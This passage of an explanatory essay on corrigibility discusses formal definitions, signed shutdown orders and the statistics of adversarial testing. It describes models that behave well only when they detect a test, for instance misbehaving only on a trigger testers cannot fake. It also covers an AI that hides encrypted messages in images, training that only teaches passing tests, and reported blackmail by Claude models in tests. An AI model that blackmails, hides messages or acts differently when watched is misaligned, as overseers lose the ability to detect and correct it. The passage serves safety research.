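These formal approaches replace one difficult concept with several smaller ones that people still have to specify or teach. Nayebi's truthfulness score requires a way to determine whether each statement is true. It also permits true statements that mislead, and Nayebi relies on the low-impact score to block those that would have irreversible effects. The low-impact score depends on which features of the world the designers choose to preserve.

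Hudson's definition depends on knowing which channels are designated. In the grid, the designer decides which shutdown tile is official. An agent in someone's home would have to distinguish official corrections from forged messages, jokes, guests' orders and commands hidden in files.

Shutdown tests on coding agents suggest that a digital signature can make it much easier for an AI to recognize a legitimate order. This is an improvement because engineers know more about protecting a signing key than about teaching an AI what makes an order legitimate. But a signature shows only that somebody used the key. Prince could sign an order at gunpoint, and he might still have the key after an illness that changed his memories and values. His household could require a second person's signature for drastic changes, but somebody would have to decide which changes are drastic.

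### Searching for failures

Labelers, designers and the agent can all overlook a case that matters, so it makes sense to search for such cases deliberately. Adversarial training, Christiano's main hope for corrigible behavior on every input, searches for inputs on which the model fails and then trains the model on them.

The more reliable the agent has to be, the more often the search must find bad cases compared with ordinary use. Suppose a robot will face ten million situations over its lifetime, and its makers want at most a 1% chance that it will ever misbehave. Then at most about one situation in a billion can be a bad case. To be 95% confident of this, the makers would have to run about three billion ordinary test cases without a failure. If a deliberate search finds bad cases 10,000 times as often as ordinary testing does, 300,000 tests without a failure would be enough.

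Nobody can measure that advantage for a kind of failure nobody has imagined. The advantage may also disappear if the agent can tell a test from real life. For example, an agent might misbehave only when it sees something testers cannot fake, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody can yet factor. Christiano's proposal to look for suspicious thoughts could help, because such thoughts might appear long before the trigger does.

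The searchers also have to recognize a failure when they find one. Taylor and colleagues describe an AI that makes pictures of cats and hides encrypted messages in tiny color variations. If the variations would look random anyway, even a more intelligent inspector could not tell these pictures from innocent ones without the key. In other cases, people can see what the agent did but disagree about the label. Taylor and colleagues warn that adversarial training needs correct labels for many strange examples, which people may find hard to judge. They also warn that other examples still fool networks trained this way.

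Gillen's worry that training on a failure may only teach an AI to pass the test has some experimental support. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial situations similar to the company's blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those examples, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, whose training had relied more on principles and varied data. In experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Developers can limit this problem by keeping some kinds of tests entirely out of training.

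Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine, for every agent that someone may have tampered with, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. But checking a limited number of steps is possible in principle, so developers could approve an agent for a fixed period and test it again before renewing the approval.
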